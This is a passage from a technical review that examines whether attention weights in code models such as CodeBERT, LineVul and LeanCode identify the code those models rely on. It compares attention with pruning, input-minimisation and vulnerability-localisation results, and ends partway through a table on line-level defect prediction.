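$$a(S) = \sum_{t \in S} w(t)\,a(t), \qquad w(t) = \frac{\exp(a(t))}{\sum_{u \in S}\exp(a(u))}.$$

But a softmax depends on the differences between its inputs, and these inputs are all close to zero. The largest difference in the range above is about 0.029, and $\exp(0.029)$ is 1.03. So the token with the most attention in the corpus gets a weight only 3% higher than the token with the least, despite having over 500 times as much attention. For tokens in this range, $a(S)$ can therefore be at most 3% above the plain mean.

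For a statement made of just those two tokens, the weights are 0.507 and 0.493, and the score is 0.0149, barely different from the plain mean of 0.0147. Dividing each token's attention by the statement's total, without the exponential, would give weights of 0.998 and 0.002 and a score of 0.0293. That would have penalised the unimportant token, as Zhang and colleagues intended. Their text describes $w(t)$ as normalised over the whole corpus, while the formula normalises within the statement. The weights would be nearly uniform either way.

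In practice, then, DietCode describes statements by their mean attention per token. When it comes to choosing which statements to keep, Zhang and colleagues found that this favoured short ones, so they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by the number of tokens $N$:

$$a'(S) = \frac{a(S) - \min a}{\max a - \min a} \times N.$$

Multiplying by length largely turns the mean back into a sum. Suppose the minimum and maximum are those of the paper's Java statement types, $2.32 \times 10^{-3}$ and $4.11 \times 10^{-3}$. A method signature with the maximum attention and 10 tokens gets a value of 10. An `if` statement in one of its examples has an attention of $2.92 \times 10^{-3}$, which rescales to 0.34, so it would need about 30 tokens to match the signature. A statement with the minimum attention gets 0 at any length. Multiplying by length is reasonable here because the selection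 has a token budget, and a longer statement uses more of it.

DietCode also looks up its scores instead of computing them for each program. It stores one value per token and one per type of statement, so every `if` condition in every program has the same score before the length correction. This saves a great deal of computation, but a stored average can't reflect how a token's attention depends on the surrounding code. Because the scores are the same in every program, they can't explain why a classifier gave a particular program its label, however well they work for shortening programs.

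### Which kinds of statement score highest

Zhang and colleagues sorted about 85,000 Java statements into 21 types. Method signatures had the highest average attention, at $4.11 \times 10^{-3}$, and `case` statements had the lowest, at $2.32 \times 10^{-3}$. Return statements, arithmetic and calls to other functions also scored high, while `for` and `while` scored low. The standard deviation across types was only $0.49 \times 10^{-3}$. In Python, signatures led by a wider margin, at $6.86 \times 10^{-3}$. `return` came second, and `break` and `continue` came last. The Python figures are rougher because the dataset had lost its indentation, so Zhang and colleagues had to split the code into statements at symbols such as `=` and `)`, which can cut an assignment in two.

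A statement's score is close to the mean of its tokens' attention, so statement types made up of high-attention tokens score highest, and signatures contain many such tokens. Among Java keywords, `private` scored highest, at $1.15 \times 10^{-2}$, and `public` and `static` were also near the top, while `if` and `switch` scored lower. That ranking presumably excludes type names, because `boolean` is also a keyword and scored more than twice as high as `private`. Zhang and colleagues suggest that modifiers such as `public` matter because they mark the start of a signature.

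Method length might explain part of the ranking. In a method with $n$ tokens, the average weight a token receives is $1/n$, because each row's weights sum to 1 across $n$ columns. That average is 0.02 in a 50-token method and 0.002 in a 500-token method. Every method has a signature, but `case` appears only in methods with a `switch`, which are probably longer than most. The gap between signatures and `case` statements is less than twofold, so a modest difference in method length could produce it. Zhang and colleagues mention no correction for length, such as multiplying each weight by $n$ before averaging.

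Length can't fully explain the pattern, because the same pattern appears within a single method. In their example, which reads a file, the signature again gets the most attention, while declarations that set a variable to `null` and the `if` that closes the file get little. But a signature always comes first in a method, so its score could reflect its position as well as its content. Shuffling the statements before measuring attention would help separate the two effects.

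Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude from the low scores of loops and branches that CodeBERT is limited in learning structure. The scores don't really support this, because the vectors of other statements can carry information from a loop header that gets little attention itself. The scores also come from the pre-trained CodeBERT, before any training to assign labels. A classifier fine-tuned to recognise sorting algorithms might attend to loops and comparisons much more, because nearly all sorting methods have similar signatures.

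They also note that their results agree with a study of how programmers summarise code, in which developers usually began with the function's name and sometimes skipped structural details. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this agreement makes the scores more plausible but not more faithful. It may also reflect the task, since a function's name is a sensible place to start a summary, but someone looking for a missing length check would have to read the body.

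## Can code that gets little attention be removed?

If high attention marks the code a model relies on, the model should still work well without the code that gets little attention. Most of the researchers who tested this wanted to save computing time, because the time self-attention takes grows with the square of the input length. They removed the code with low attention scores, sometimes half of a program, and measured how well the model still did its task.

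The usual task is code search. A model predicts whether a piece of code matches an English description, and these predictions rank the candidates for each description. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. It is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

The meaning of a pruning result depends on whether the training programs are pruned too. Some researchers shorten both the training and test programs. If the model then does well, the remaining code contains enough information for the task, but a model trained on whole programs might still have relied on the removed code. Others train on whole programs and shorten only the test inputs. This shows what an existing model needs, which is closer to what people want from an attention map.

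### Packing statements into a knapsack

DietCode shortens both the training and the test programs. It treats the choice of statements as a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The weight of a statement $s$ is its number of tokens $|s|$, and its value $v(s)$ is its stored attention score, rescaled and multiplied by its length. For a target of $L$ tokens, DietCode solves

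$$\max \sum_s x_s\, v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s x_s\, |s| \le L + \max_s |s|, \qquad x_s \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $x_s$ is 1 if the statement stays. The extra room lets in about one statement too many. DietCode then repeatedly deletes the least attended token from the least attended statement until $L$ tokens remain. Because length counts towards both value and weight, the value per token is just the rescaled score. The procedure therefore mostly keeps the kinds of statement with the highest average attention.

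Zhang and colleagues show this with a file-reading method, which they cut from 118 tokens to 60. Packing leaves 77 tokens, and trimming removes 17 more. The shortened method keeps the signature, the return statement and the calls that open, read and close the file. It loses the `catch` block and the declaration of `chars`, the array that receives the file's contents. The code no longer compiles, but a programmer could still tell what it does.

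The researchers compared DietCode with two alternatives, dropping tokens at random and keeping the tokens that are most frequent in the whole collection. The table gives CodeBERT's results with the code cut to 60% of its original length. Summaries are scored with BLEU, which here measures overlap with a human-written description.

| Code the model gets | Search, Java | Search, Python | Summaries, Java | Summaries, Python |
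|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.74 | 0.84 | 18.95 | 19.04 |
| Chosen by attention | 0.71 | 0.81 | 17.29 | 17.08 |
| Random tokens | 0.68 | 0.80 | 15.63 | 16.04 |
| Frequent tokens | 0.66 | 0.78 | 16.13 | 16.55 |

Removing the code that got the least attention worked better than random removal in every comparison. On Java search, it halved the loss, from 0.06 to 0.03. In Python, it was better by only 0.01, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be because Python has fewer brackets and other auxiliary tokens to discard.

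The advantage is harder to credit to the statement scores alone. When Zhang and colleagues ran only the packing step, the Java search score was about 0.68, the same as when they removed random tokens. When they pruned by token scores alone, the results got worse even faster as they removed more code. Only the combination did better. They also didn't try removing random *statements*, which would have been a closer comparison.

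The 60% may also be less drastic than it sounds, because it refers to the model's input limit, which Zhang and colleagues lowered from 200 tokens to 120. *Natural Is the Best* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 113 tokens per Java method in the same collection. Many methods would therefore already fit under the lower limit and lose little or nothing, which would shrink both the overall loss and the differences between the strategies.

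### Rules based on removal instead of attention

Wang and colleagues argued that pruning shouldn't depend on attention, because attention patterns vary with the model and its training data. They computed DietCode's token scores using CodeBERT and then using CodeT5, a transformer that can also generate text. The rank correlation between the two models' lists of top tokens was only 0.43.

They instead removed whole categories of tokens, retrained the models and measured how much performance dropped. These results are for CodeBERT on Java search. The categories overlap, so the shares don't sum to 100%.

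| Category removed | Share of all tokens | Fall in search score |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols (brackets, separators, operators) | 51.4% | 2.8% |
| Method calls | 37.5% | 8.2% |
| Method signature | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Identifiers | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Control structures, with their conditions | 11.9% | 3.8% |

Attention scores match part of this table. Signatures had the highest average attention in the DietCode study, and removing them hurts performance. Loops and branches had little attention and matter less. But in the file-reading example, closing braces and semicolons also got high attention, even though the models can do without nearly all such symbols.

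SlimCode, the method that Wang and colleagues built from these results, uses hand-written rules to sort tokens into eight levels of importance and removes the least important first. Symbols are removed early and signature tokens last. With nominally half of the code removed, CodeBERT's search score was 0.719 with SlimCode and 0.651 with DietCode, compared with about 0.74 for whole code. SlimCode also scored higher than DietCode at every other removal level and on summaries. Its rules draw on the measured effects of removing each category of token, not on attention. A coarse form of deletion testing therefore worked better in this comparison than DietCode's use of attention.

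In the same experiments, DietCode scored 0.702 with 10% removed, no better than random removal at 0.706. At 50%, DietCode beat random removal, which scored 0.611. However, the random runs removed a fixed share of tokens from every method, whereas SlimCode's algorithm trims only methods that exceed the limit, so the random scores may come from a larger cut.

### Pruning the input of a trained model

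Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LEANCODE*, trained their models on whole programs and shortened only the test inputs. Four of the five had also worked on SlimCode, but they returned to attention for LeanCode. They argued that DietCode had used the wrong weights. For search, LeanCode uses only the last-layer attention of the summary token, which is the classifier's input. For generating summaries, it uses the attention from the text generator to the code. It also averages each token's attention separately for each kind of statement.

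The table gives CodeBERT's search scores, which start from about 0.73 on whole code.

| Tokens removed | DietCode | SlimCode | LeanCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.663 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| 20% | 0.598 | 0.726 | 0.719 |
| 30% | 0.529 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| 40% | 0.502 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.594 | 0.688 |

Removing half the code with LeanCode lowered performance by 5.23% on CodeBERT and 5.48% on CodeT5, compared with 40.9% and 24.9% with DietCode. LeanCode's loss was larger on code summarization, at 10% to 11%. SlimCode kept up with LeanCode until about 30% of the code was removed, then fell behind. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SlimCode's use of only eight levels to rank tokens, which is too coarse to rank those that remain once the punctuation is gone.

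Results like these depend heavily on retraining. Removing all symbols, about half the tokens, lowered CodeBERT's performance by only 2.8% when it was retrained on the shortened code. The half of the tokens that SlimCode removes first is also mostly symbols, but removing it from the input of an already trained CodeBERT lowered performance by 18%. The trained model evidently depended on punctuation that the task doesn't require, or at least on its input looking like normal code. Good results after retraining are therefore weak evidence that a trained classifier ignores the removed code.

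LeanCode's gain on search comes almost entirely from its scores. When its developers used those scores in DietCode's packing procedure and removed half the code, CodeBERT's search performance fell by 6.1%, compared with 40.9% using DietCode's own scores. This is the best evidence from pruning that attention can identify which code a trained model relies on, if the right weights are used. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because LeanCode changed the layer, the rows of the attention table and the averaging at once.

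Some of LeanCode's success could come simply from keeping method signatures. The summary token's average attention to tokens in signatures was more than eight times its average attention to tokens in return statements, the next highest category. A method's name often resembles its description, so a rule that only protected the signature might also do well. SlimCode has such a rule and still fell behind LeanCode, which suggests that LeanCode's finer ranking helps when much of the code is removed. The LeanCode experiments didn't include random removal, so it isn't clear how much performance would have remained without any ranking.

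The SlimCode study included random removal in one test, without retraining. GPT-4 judged whether 400 pieces of code matched their descriptions. Half the descriptions were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4 was right 85% of the time on whole code. With half the code removed, it was right 63% of the time when tokens were removed at random, 56% with DietCode and 87% with SlimCode. DietCode did worse than random removal at all five levels of removal. Its attention scores came from a smaller model, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4's own attention. DietCode also deletes whole statements, which are harder to infer from what remains than scattered tokens. When the LeanCode study repeated the test with GPT-4o and told it that the code was incomplete, all three methods scored between 76% and 83%, compared with 82% for whole code.

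### Searching for the smallest sufficient input

One can rerun the model after each deletion to check whether its prediction has changed, instead of relying on a score to choose what to delete. Software engineers have long used *delta debugging* to shrink an input that crashes a program. Rabin and colleagues used it to shrink programs while keeping a model's prediction the same.

The search splits the input into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the input without each part. If any of these shorter versions keeps the prediction, the search continues from there. Otherwise it splits the input more finely. Suppose a prediction needs only tokens 3 and 6 of eight:

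1. Neither half keeps the prediction, because each contains only one of the two tokens.
2. The search splits the input into four pairs. No pair is enough alone, but the prediction survives without tokens 1 and 2, and then without 7 and 8.
3. Tokens 3 to 6 remain. Again neither half is enough, so the search tries single tokens and can drop 4 and then 5.
4. Dropping either 3 or 6 changes the prediction, so the search stops.

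The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single remaining token changes the prediction. A smaller input with the same prediction might still exist, since removing two tokens together sometimes preserves the prediction even when removing either one alone changes it.

The remaining code was often just a small clue. For example, an Android method named `onCreate` passes its argument to the parent class's `onCreate` and then sets up the screen. When Rabin and colleagues removed single characters instead of tokens, code2vec still predicted the name from `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` with a confidence of 0.79, even though everything specific to Android was gone. In another example, a Python function wrongly passes `mtime` where it should pass `name`. A recurrent network needed the call that contains the mistake, while a transformer needed a later assignment to `mtime`, which looks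 odd after the variable's earlier use. Both clues point to the bug, but a programmer would find the shortened functions very hard to read.

Wrong predictions didn't need more code than correct ones. On average, the search removed 64.8% of the input for wrong predictions and 62.9% for correct ones.

Which code survives also depends on what the search is allowed to delete. In one example, code2vec correctly named a method `main`. Deleting nodes of the syntax tree reduced the method to `void f(String args) {}`, while deleting characters left a call to `Main` in the body. Either the argument or the call therefore seems to have been enough for code2vec to predict the name. A minimal input shows one set of code that suffices, but the deleted code may still have contributed to the original prediction.

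#### The comparison with attention

Rabin and colleagues made the only direct comparison between these surviving tokens and attention, and found the overlaps of 64% to 86% reported earlier. For the transformer, the most attended tokens exactly matched the surviving ones in more than 550 of 1,000 bug-free functions, though this is less impressive because variables could not be deleted.

The 64% for code2vec may understate how well attention did. Code2vec needs input that parses, and the search tried about 351 shortened versions of each method, of which only 37 parsed and about 34 of those kept the prediction. Shortened versions therefore failed far more often because they didn't parse than because the prediction changed. Many surviving tokens were probably there to satisfy the grammar, so low attention on them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

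*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) deletes only what the grammar allows to be removed, so no attempts are wasted on invalid programs. This worked better than the original search in tests with two models.

### When the warning outlives the bug

For a vulnerability detector, one can also check whether the minimal input still contains the vulnerability. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) did this for a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They trained the detectors on whole functions, then shortened each vulnerable function that a detector had correctly flagged. Every shortened version had to compile and could not contain a new bug. They then used Infer, a conventional program analyser, to check whether the original bug was still there.

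Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Suneja and colleagues' *signal-aware recall* counts only the flagged functions whose minimal version still contains the original bug. The ranges cover the three detectors, and the last column follows from the other two columns.

| Functions | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Correct warnings that persisted without the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
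| Generated buffer overflows (s-bAbI) | 95% to 100% | 58% to 63% | 37% to 39% |
| Synthetic test suite (Juliet) | 99% to 100% | 76% to 77% | 23% |
| Real code from GitHub | 55% to 70% | 46% to 61% | 13% to 16% |

One Juliet function copies 11 characters into a buffer that holds 10. Its minimal version keeps the declarations and an empty `for` loop, but not the line that does the copying. The convolutional network still classified this version as vulnerable. A heat map that highlighted the copying line would have looked convincing, even though the network gave the same classification without it.

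On the two artificial collections, the three detectors agreed on at least 91% of the functions whose minimal versions kept the bug, despite their very different designs. They had probably learned the same quirks of the data. The detectors also had their highest recall on these collections and lost the most recall there, so a near-perfect score on them is a poor reason to trust a detector.

The true shares in the last column could be higher. About 13% of the flagged GitHub functions couldn't be shrunk at all, mainly because they didn't compile in the test setup, and where a 1-minimal input kept the bug, an even smaller one might have lost it. But a warning that persists without the bug doesn't prove that the detector ignored the bug in the full function, because the bug and the quirk could each have been enough to trigger the warning. A detector with only two labels might also label any stripped-down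 snippet vulnerable by default.

Suneja and colleagues didn't compare the surviving code with attention weights, which they could have read from the final layer of their graph network. Such a comparison would show whether attention is higher on the bug or the quirk when they are in different parts of the code.

### Why the search costs so much more

Attention-based pruning takes little computation because it looks up stored scores. LeanCode points out that computing fresh attention for each input would defeat the purpose, since the model has nearly finished its work by the time the weights are available. Collecting the scores added about 5% to training time. Because the method relies on stored scores, the pruning results show how useful attention is on average, but not whether the attention map of a particular program is right.

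Input minimisation must rerun the model for each candidate, and the number of candidates can grow with the square of the program's length. Rabin and colleagues' search took 106 seconds per method for code2vec and about three seconds for the transformer. Suneja and colleagues needed an average of 119 seconds per GitHub function and almost 15 minutes for the slowest. When Zhang and colleagues ran Rabin and colleagues' tool on 50 Java functions, it took 104 minutes, and they estimated that their full collection of over a million functions would take more than 30,000 hours. DietCode, by contrast, can process 10,000 functions in two minutes.

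That rules out minimisation as a way to speed up a model. But someone who wants to know why a detector flagged one function can usually wait two minutes, and the answer is based on the model's behaviour on that function instead of an average over a hundred thousand others.

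## Does a detector's attention find the vulnerable lines?

People usually look at a vulnerability detector's attention map to find the faulty code, and may care little about how the detector produced its prediction. Even an unfaithful map could therefore be useful to them. Researchers can test this use directly by checking whether the highest-scored lines include the ones that developers later repaired.

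The main evidence that attention finds the vulnerable lines comes from LineVul, a detector that Fu and Tantithamthavorn trained and tested on Big-Vul. Big-Vul contains 188,636 C and C++ functions, 10,900 of them vulnerable, from 348 open-source projects. LineVul flagged 86% of the vulnerable functions in the test set, and 97% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score was 0.91, compared with 0.35 for the best of the seven other detectors they tested.

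They then ranked the lines of each correctly flagged function by attention. In 65% of these functions, at least one vulnerable line was in the top ten. The figure was 52% to 58% for five attribution methods run on the same detector, and 15% for CppCheck, a conventional analyser that searches for known patterns. The median number of harmless lines ranked above the first vulnerable one was one for attention, compared with three or four for the attribution methods. Attention also did best when only the top three or five lines counted.

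### What a place in the top ten is worth

Any ranking of a function with ten lines or fewer puts every line in the top ten. Fu and Tantithamthavorn point out that 16% of the vulnerable functions have fewer than ten lines. If such functions were equally common among those the detector flagged, ranking by attention put a vulnerable line in the top ten for about 58% of the longer functions.

Random picks can also succeed in longer functions, because many contain several vulnerable lines. If a share $p$ of the lines is vulnerable, the probability that ten randomly picked lines include at least one vulnerable line is about $1-(1-p)^{10}$. The table applies this formula to the shares that Fu and Tantithamthavorn give for Big-Vul.

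| Vulnerable share of the function's lines | Chance of a hit in ten random lines |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (first quartile) | 22% |
| 7% (median) | 52% |
| 20% (third quartile) | 89% |

Averaged over all the vulnerable functions, a random ranking would therefore score at least 41%, and probably a little over 50%. Fu and Tantithamthavorn didn't test one. By this measure, the attribution methods may have been no better than chance, and attention may have beaten chance by only about ten percentage points.

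The count of false alarms is stronger evidence for attention. In a function where 7% of the lines are vulnerable, a random ranking would typically put eight or nine harmless lines ahead of the first vulnerable one, whereas attention typically put one. The low median also suggests that some functions had no line to find. If the top two lines were enough in half of the functions, checking the next eight found a vulnerable line in at most another 15% of functions. In the remaining functions, the vulnerable lines may have been beyond the 512-token limit, or nobody may have labelled any.

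Ranking lines by length alone would probably beat a random order too, because a repair is more likely to change a long call than a closing brace or a blank line. LineVul's summed scores favour long lines, so without a comparison against length ranking, we can't tell how much of its success comes from anything the attention learned.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn also measured the effort of searching the whole test set. A reader who starts with the functions the detector is most confident are vulnerable, and reads each function's lines in order of attention, finds 20% of all the vulnerable lines after reading 0.75% of the code, or about 3,800 lines. Roughly one in four of the lines read would be vulnerable, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the whole test set. Much of this reduction in reading comes from the ranking of functions. With the same detector, but with lines ranked by the attribution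 methods instead of attention, the reader would need to read 1.06% to 1.60% of the code to find the same share of vulnerable lines.

### Functions with no line to find

In *LocVul*, Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues repeated the attention experiment ten times with different random seeds. They removed functions that lacked line labels, and the top-ten figure rose to 71.4%, with a median of two false alarms. On average, 1.9 of the ten highest-ranked lines were vulnerable. The result is therefore reproducible, and missing labels probably lowered the original figure.

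A line is usually labeled vulnerable if the fix deleted or changed it, so a function whose fix only adds code gets no labels. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents a new collection of vulnerable functions, finds that 32.6% of its vulnerable C and C++ functions have such fixes. It computes candidate statements from the edit for 99.3% of the functions without labels. Whether these are the right lines depends partly on how "vulnerable" is defined, as with the unchecked buffer copy that Haque and colleagues describe.

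Some of the evidence that a function is vulnerable may lie outside the function. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, report that nine in ten papers in this field define the task as deciding whether a single function contains a security flaw. Based on their experience as security researchers, they would often want to know how other code calls the function before deciding. If the answer depends on the caller, no line of the function fully justifies the label, and a detector's correct prediction must come from chance or some other clue.

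### Attention and risky statements

In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) compared attention with two things a conventional analyser would examine, rather than with the repair labels. The first was potentially vulnerable statements, such as calls to `malloc` or `strcpy`, array accesses, pointer dereferences and arithmetic. The second was buggy paths, the sequences of statements that the analyser Infer reports as leading to a bug. They trained four transformers, including LineVul, on four collections of C and C++ functions.

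For each program, let $B$ be the set of $k$ tokens in the risky statements. Steenhoek and colleagues took the $k$ tokens at either end of the strongest attention links, called this set $M$, and computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|}.$$

A token could therefore get into $M$ through the attention it gave to other tokens as well as the attention it received, unlike in LineVul's ranking. The median overlap was between 10% and 20% for every model and collection. The two sets are the same size, so 18% to 33% of the chosen tokens were in risky statements. Four attribution methods gave medians in the same range. For buggy paths, every method's median overlap was below 7%.

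Individual heads varied more. Most averaged 20% to 30%, and a few reached 40% on Big-Vul and 50% on D2A, a dataset whose labels come from Infer's reports. A head would do well just by following symbols such as `[` and `->`, since they mark array and pointer accesses, so the high-scoring heads hadn't necessarily learned to recognise bugs.

Steenhoek and colleagues concluded that the models' attention aligns only weakly with risky statements, but they did not report the overlap expected by chance. Risky statements are common, and if they make up 30% of a program's tokens, a random choice would give an overlap of about 18%. The results would then be compatible with attention that ignores risky statements. If those statements made up only 5% of the tokens, the same results would suggest that the models do favor them.

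Even strong alignment with risky statements wouldn't show that a model had found the bug. In D2A, vulnerable functions contain no more risky statements than harmless functions do (111.1 and 111.4 on average). An array access is safe if the code has checked the index, so a detector has to connect the access with the check. That makes the low overlap with buggy paths more worrying. Infer's paths also helped produce D2A's labels, so following them should have helped a model trained on D2A predict those labels.

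They also found that models aligned better on the collections where they had higher F1 scores. This comparison is misleading because F1 depends on how common vulnerable functions are. About 53% of D2A's functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would score about 70 out of 100, more than any of the four models, which scored 57 to 68. On Big-Vul, flagging everything would score only 11, while the models scored about 40. Compared with flagging everything, the models did best on Big-Vul, where their alignment was lowest.

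Steenhoek and colleagues also tried to direct the models towards risky statements by copying those statements to the start of the input. F1 improved in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the overlap between attention and risky statements rose by between 51% and 232%. Part of that rise is automatic, since the copied tokens also counted as risky. CodeBERT's F1 on Big-Vul fell from 40.7 to 38.1 even though its overlap rose, so more attention on risky statements doesn't guarantee better detection.

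### An alignment score that hardly moves

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* compares line scores with Big-Vul's own labels. It rescales the scores of a function's lines to run from 0 to 1. If $r_l$ is the rescaled score of line $l$, and $g_l$ is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other, then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}.$$

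A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0. The experiments cover three detectors, each trained separately on Big-Vul and on Devign, a smaller collection with many wrong labels. All are tested on Big-Vul. Besides attention, the paper uses integrated gradients and relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer.

| Training data | Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
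|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

The paper concludes that non-vulnerable lines drive most of the predictions. That may well be true, but the alignment score is a poor way to show it, because a good ranking can get a low score. Suppose a function has 20 lines, the only vulnerable one has a score of 1, and the others each have 0.3. A reader who started with the highest-scoring line would find the bug immediately, yet the alignment is only 1/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.15. This partly explains why LineVul's attention can look good in one paper and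 bad in another.

The experiments also include no random or uniform scores for comparison. If every line had a score of 1, the alignment would equal the share of vulnerable lines in the function. Based on the quartiles above, that share averages at least 0.07 on Big-Vul and quite possibly more than 0.1. All the alignments in the table could therefore be about what a useless explanation would get.

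Results from the detectors trained on Devign suggest the same conclusion. Flagging every function in the test set would give an F1 of 0.11, so these detectors could barely tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones, if at all. Yet their first-layer attention was about as well aligned as that of detectors with an F1 above 0.9. This attention seems to follow something that has little to do with learning to detect vulnerabilities, and line length is an obvious candidate.

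A third set of detectors, trained on a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, had alignments near zero, but this probably reflects the rule for missed functions more than the attention. One of the three never learned to detect Big-Vul's vulnerabilities.

### Two ways to miss the line

Low attention on a vulnerable line can have two causes. The detector may depend on the line even though its attention doesn't show it, in which case the attention map is wrong. Or the detector may ignore the line and depend on something else. The map is then accurate, and the fault is in the detector, which a developer would want to know.

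| | Detector relies on the vulnerable line | Detector relies on something else |
|---|---|---|
| High attention on the line | Map is useful and may be faithful | Map is useful but hides a weak detector |
| Low attention on the line | Map misreports the detector | Map may be faithful |

Localisation accuracy doesn't show how faithfully a method explains a detector. If a detector relies on lines that aren't vulnerable, a method that correctly identifies those lines would do badly on LineVul's test. An attribution method could therefore score lower than attention because it reports the detector's behaviour more accurately. Fu and Tantithamthavorn assume that the tokens that contribute most to a prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. If that is wrong, their comparison shows which method finds more bugs, but not which one explains LineVul.

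The causes are hard to tell apart using only an attention map, as one example shows. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged a Big-Vul function that builds a file path. According to the labels, the fault is on line 14, where `strcpy` copies a name without checking that it fits. First-layer attention was low there and high on several other lines, including line 18, which calls `memcpy`. In Devign's vulnerable samples, `strcpy` appears 36 times and `memcpy` 766 times. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* suggests that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.

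The counts don't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The paper doesn't report how often `memcpy` appears in Devign's harmless functions, and if it were equally common there, it would not be a clue to vulnerability. The detector might also have used `strcpy` despite its low attention. Deleting each call in turn and rerunning the detector would help settle both doubts.

The attribution methods work differently from attention, but they also put most of their weight on unlabeled lines, which is some evidence that the fault is partly in the detectors. For LineVul and CodeT5 trained on Big-Vul, relevance propagation gave lower alignment than first-layer attention (0.085 and 0.078, versus about 0.12). If relevance propagation is the more faithful method, these two very accurate detectors depend on the vulnerable lines even less than their attention suggests. Suneja and colleagues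 found a similar problem in older detectors using deletion tests, which don't rely on any scores. Those detectors often still reported a vulnerability after the bug was gone.

### What the detectors may be using instead

LineVul's reported F1 on Big-Vul is 91, but Steenhoek and colleagues got 39 when they trained it on the same division of the data. They don't explain the gap, but a change they made to the input may be part of the reason. To give all the models the same text, they joined the tokens of each program with single spaces, which removes line breaks and indentation but leaves the meaning of the code almost unchanged.

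Several other results suggest that the layout made the difference:

- The score of 91 is not a fluke. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues got the same F1 in their own version, and *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* also reports 0.91.
- With single spaces, all four of Steenhoek and colleagues' models scored between 39 and 41. CodeT5 was among them, and a small version of it scored 93 elsewhere on Big-Vul.
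- LineVul is itself a fine-tuned CodeBERT. Yet where LineVul scored 0.91, a separately prepared CodeBERT detector scored 0.40 on the same data. The design of the network can't explain that difference, so the cause must be in how the input was prepared or how the training was done.
- When Fu and Tantithamthavorn replaced LineVul's tokeniser with one that splits code into whole words, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.42. They put this down to how the two tokenisers handle rare names, but a word-level tokeniser would normally discard the layout too.

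The most likely explanation is that vulnerable and harmless functions in Big-Vul differ in their spacing or line breaks, perhaps because of how they were extracted, and that LineVul learned the difference. None of these papers shows what the difference is. Joining tokens with spaces also makes code look unlike the code used in pre-training, which could account for some of the loss. Training LineVul twice, changing only the layout, would be a direct test. One training run took Fu and Tantithamthavorn about seven hours on a single graphics card.

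If the explanation is right, LineVul's attention found vulnerable lines even though much of the detector's accuracy came from something other than vulnerable code. The line scores come from the first layer, so they could point to likely places for a bug regardless of what the detector then used to make its prediction.

Besides layout, researchers suspect that detectors use particular tokens as shortcuts. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues describe earlier work in which the ten most influential tokens for a transformer detector were the same in vulnerable and harmless functions, and often included punctuation. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) examined false alarms by hand and found that detectors often based their predictions on specific tokens. They improved performance by up to 30%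 by changing the training data to discourage this.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested four detectors, including LineVul, on whole codebases from ten projects instead of on functions from repair commits. The detectors trained on older vulnerabilities and had to find newer ones. F1 was as much as 91 points lower than on the detectors' original data, and there were so many false alarms that the team looked into them. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because vulnerable functions are much rarer in a whole codebase, and rarity alone increases the proportion of alarms that are false. Some alarms counted as false might be right, since nobody has checked that every function without a known vulnerability is safe. Even so, a developer using these detectors would mostly see attention maps for functions with no known fault, and each map would still give some line the highest score.

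### Training on lines instead of functions

LineVul is trained only on labels for whole functions, and its attention is supposed to reveal which lines are vulnerable. DeepLineDP, which predicts ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, uses attention to find lines from even coarser labels that mark only whole files as defective. Its recurrent networks build line vectors from tokens and a file vector from lines. It then marks the lines that contain many highly attended tokens.

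Mahbub and Rahman (2023), in *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers*, retested DeepLineDP with its original code. They also built a transformer, Bugsplorer, and trained it once on file labels and once on line labels, changing only the output layer. The table gives the share of defective lines that each system ranked in the top 20% of all lines.

| Ranking | Python, random split | Python, split by time | Java, later releases |
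|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DeepLineDP | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Bugsplorer, trained on files | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
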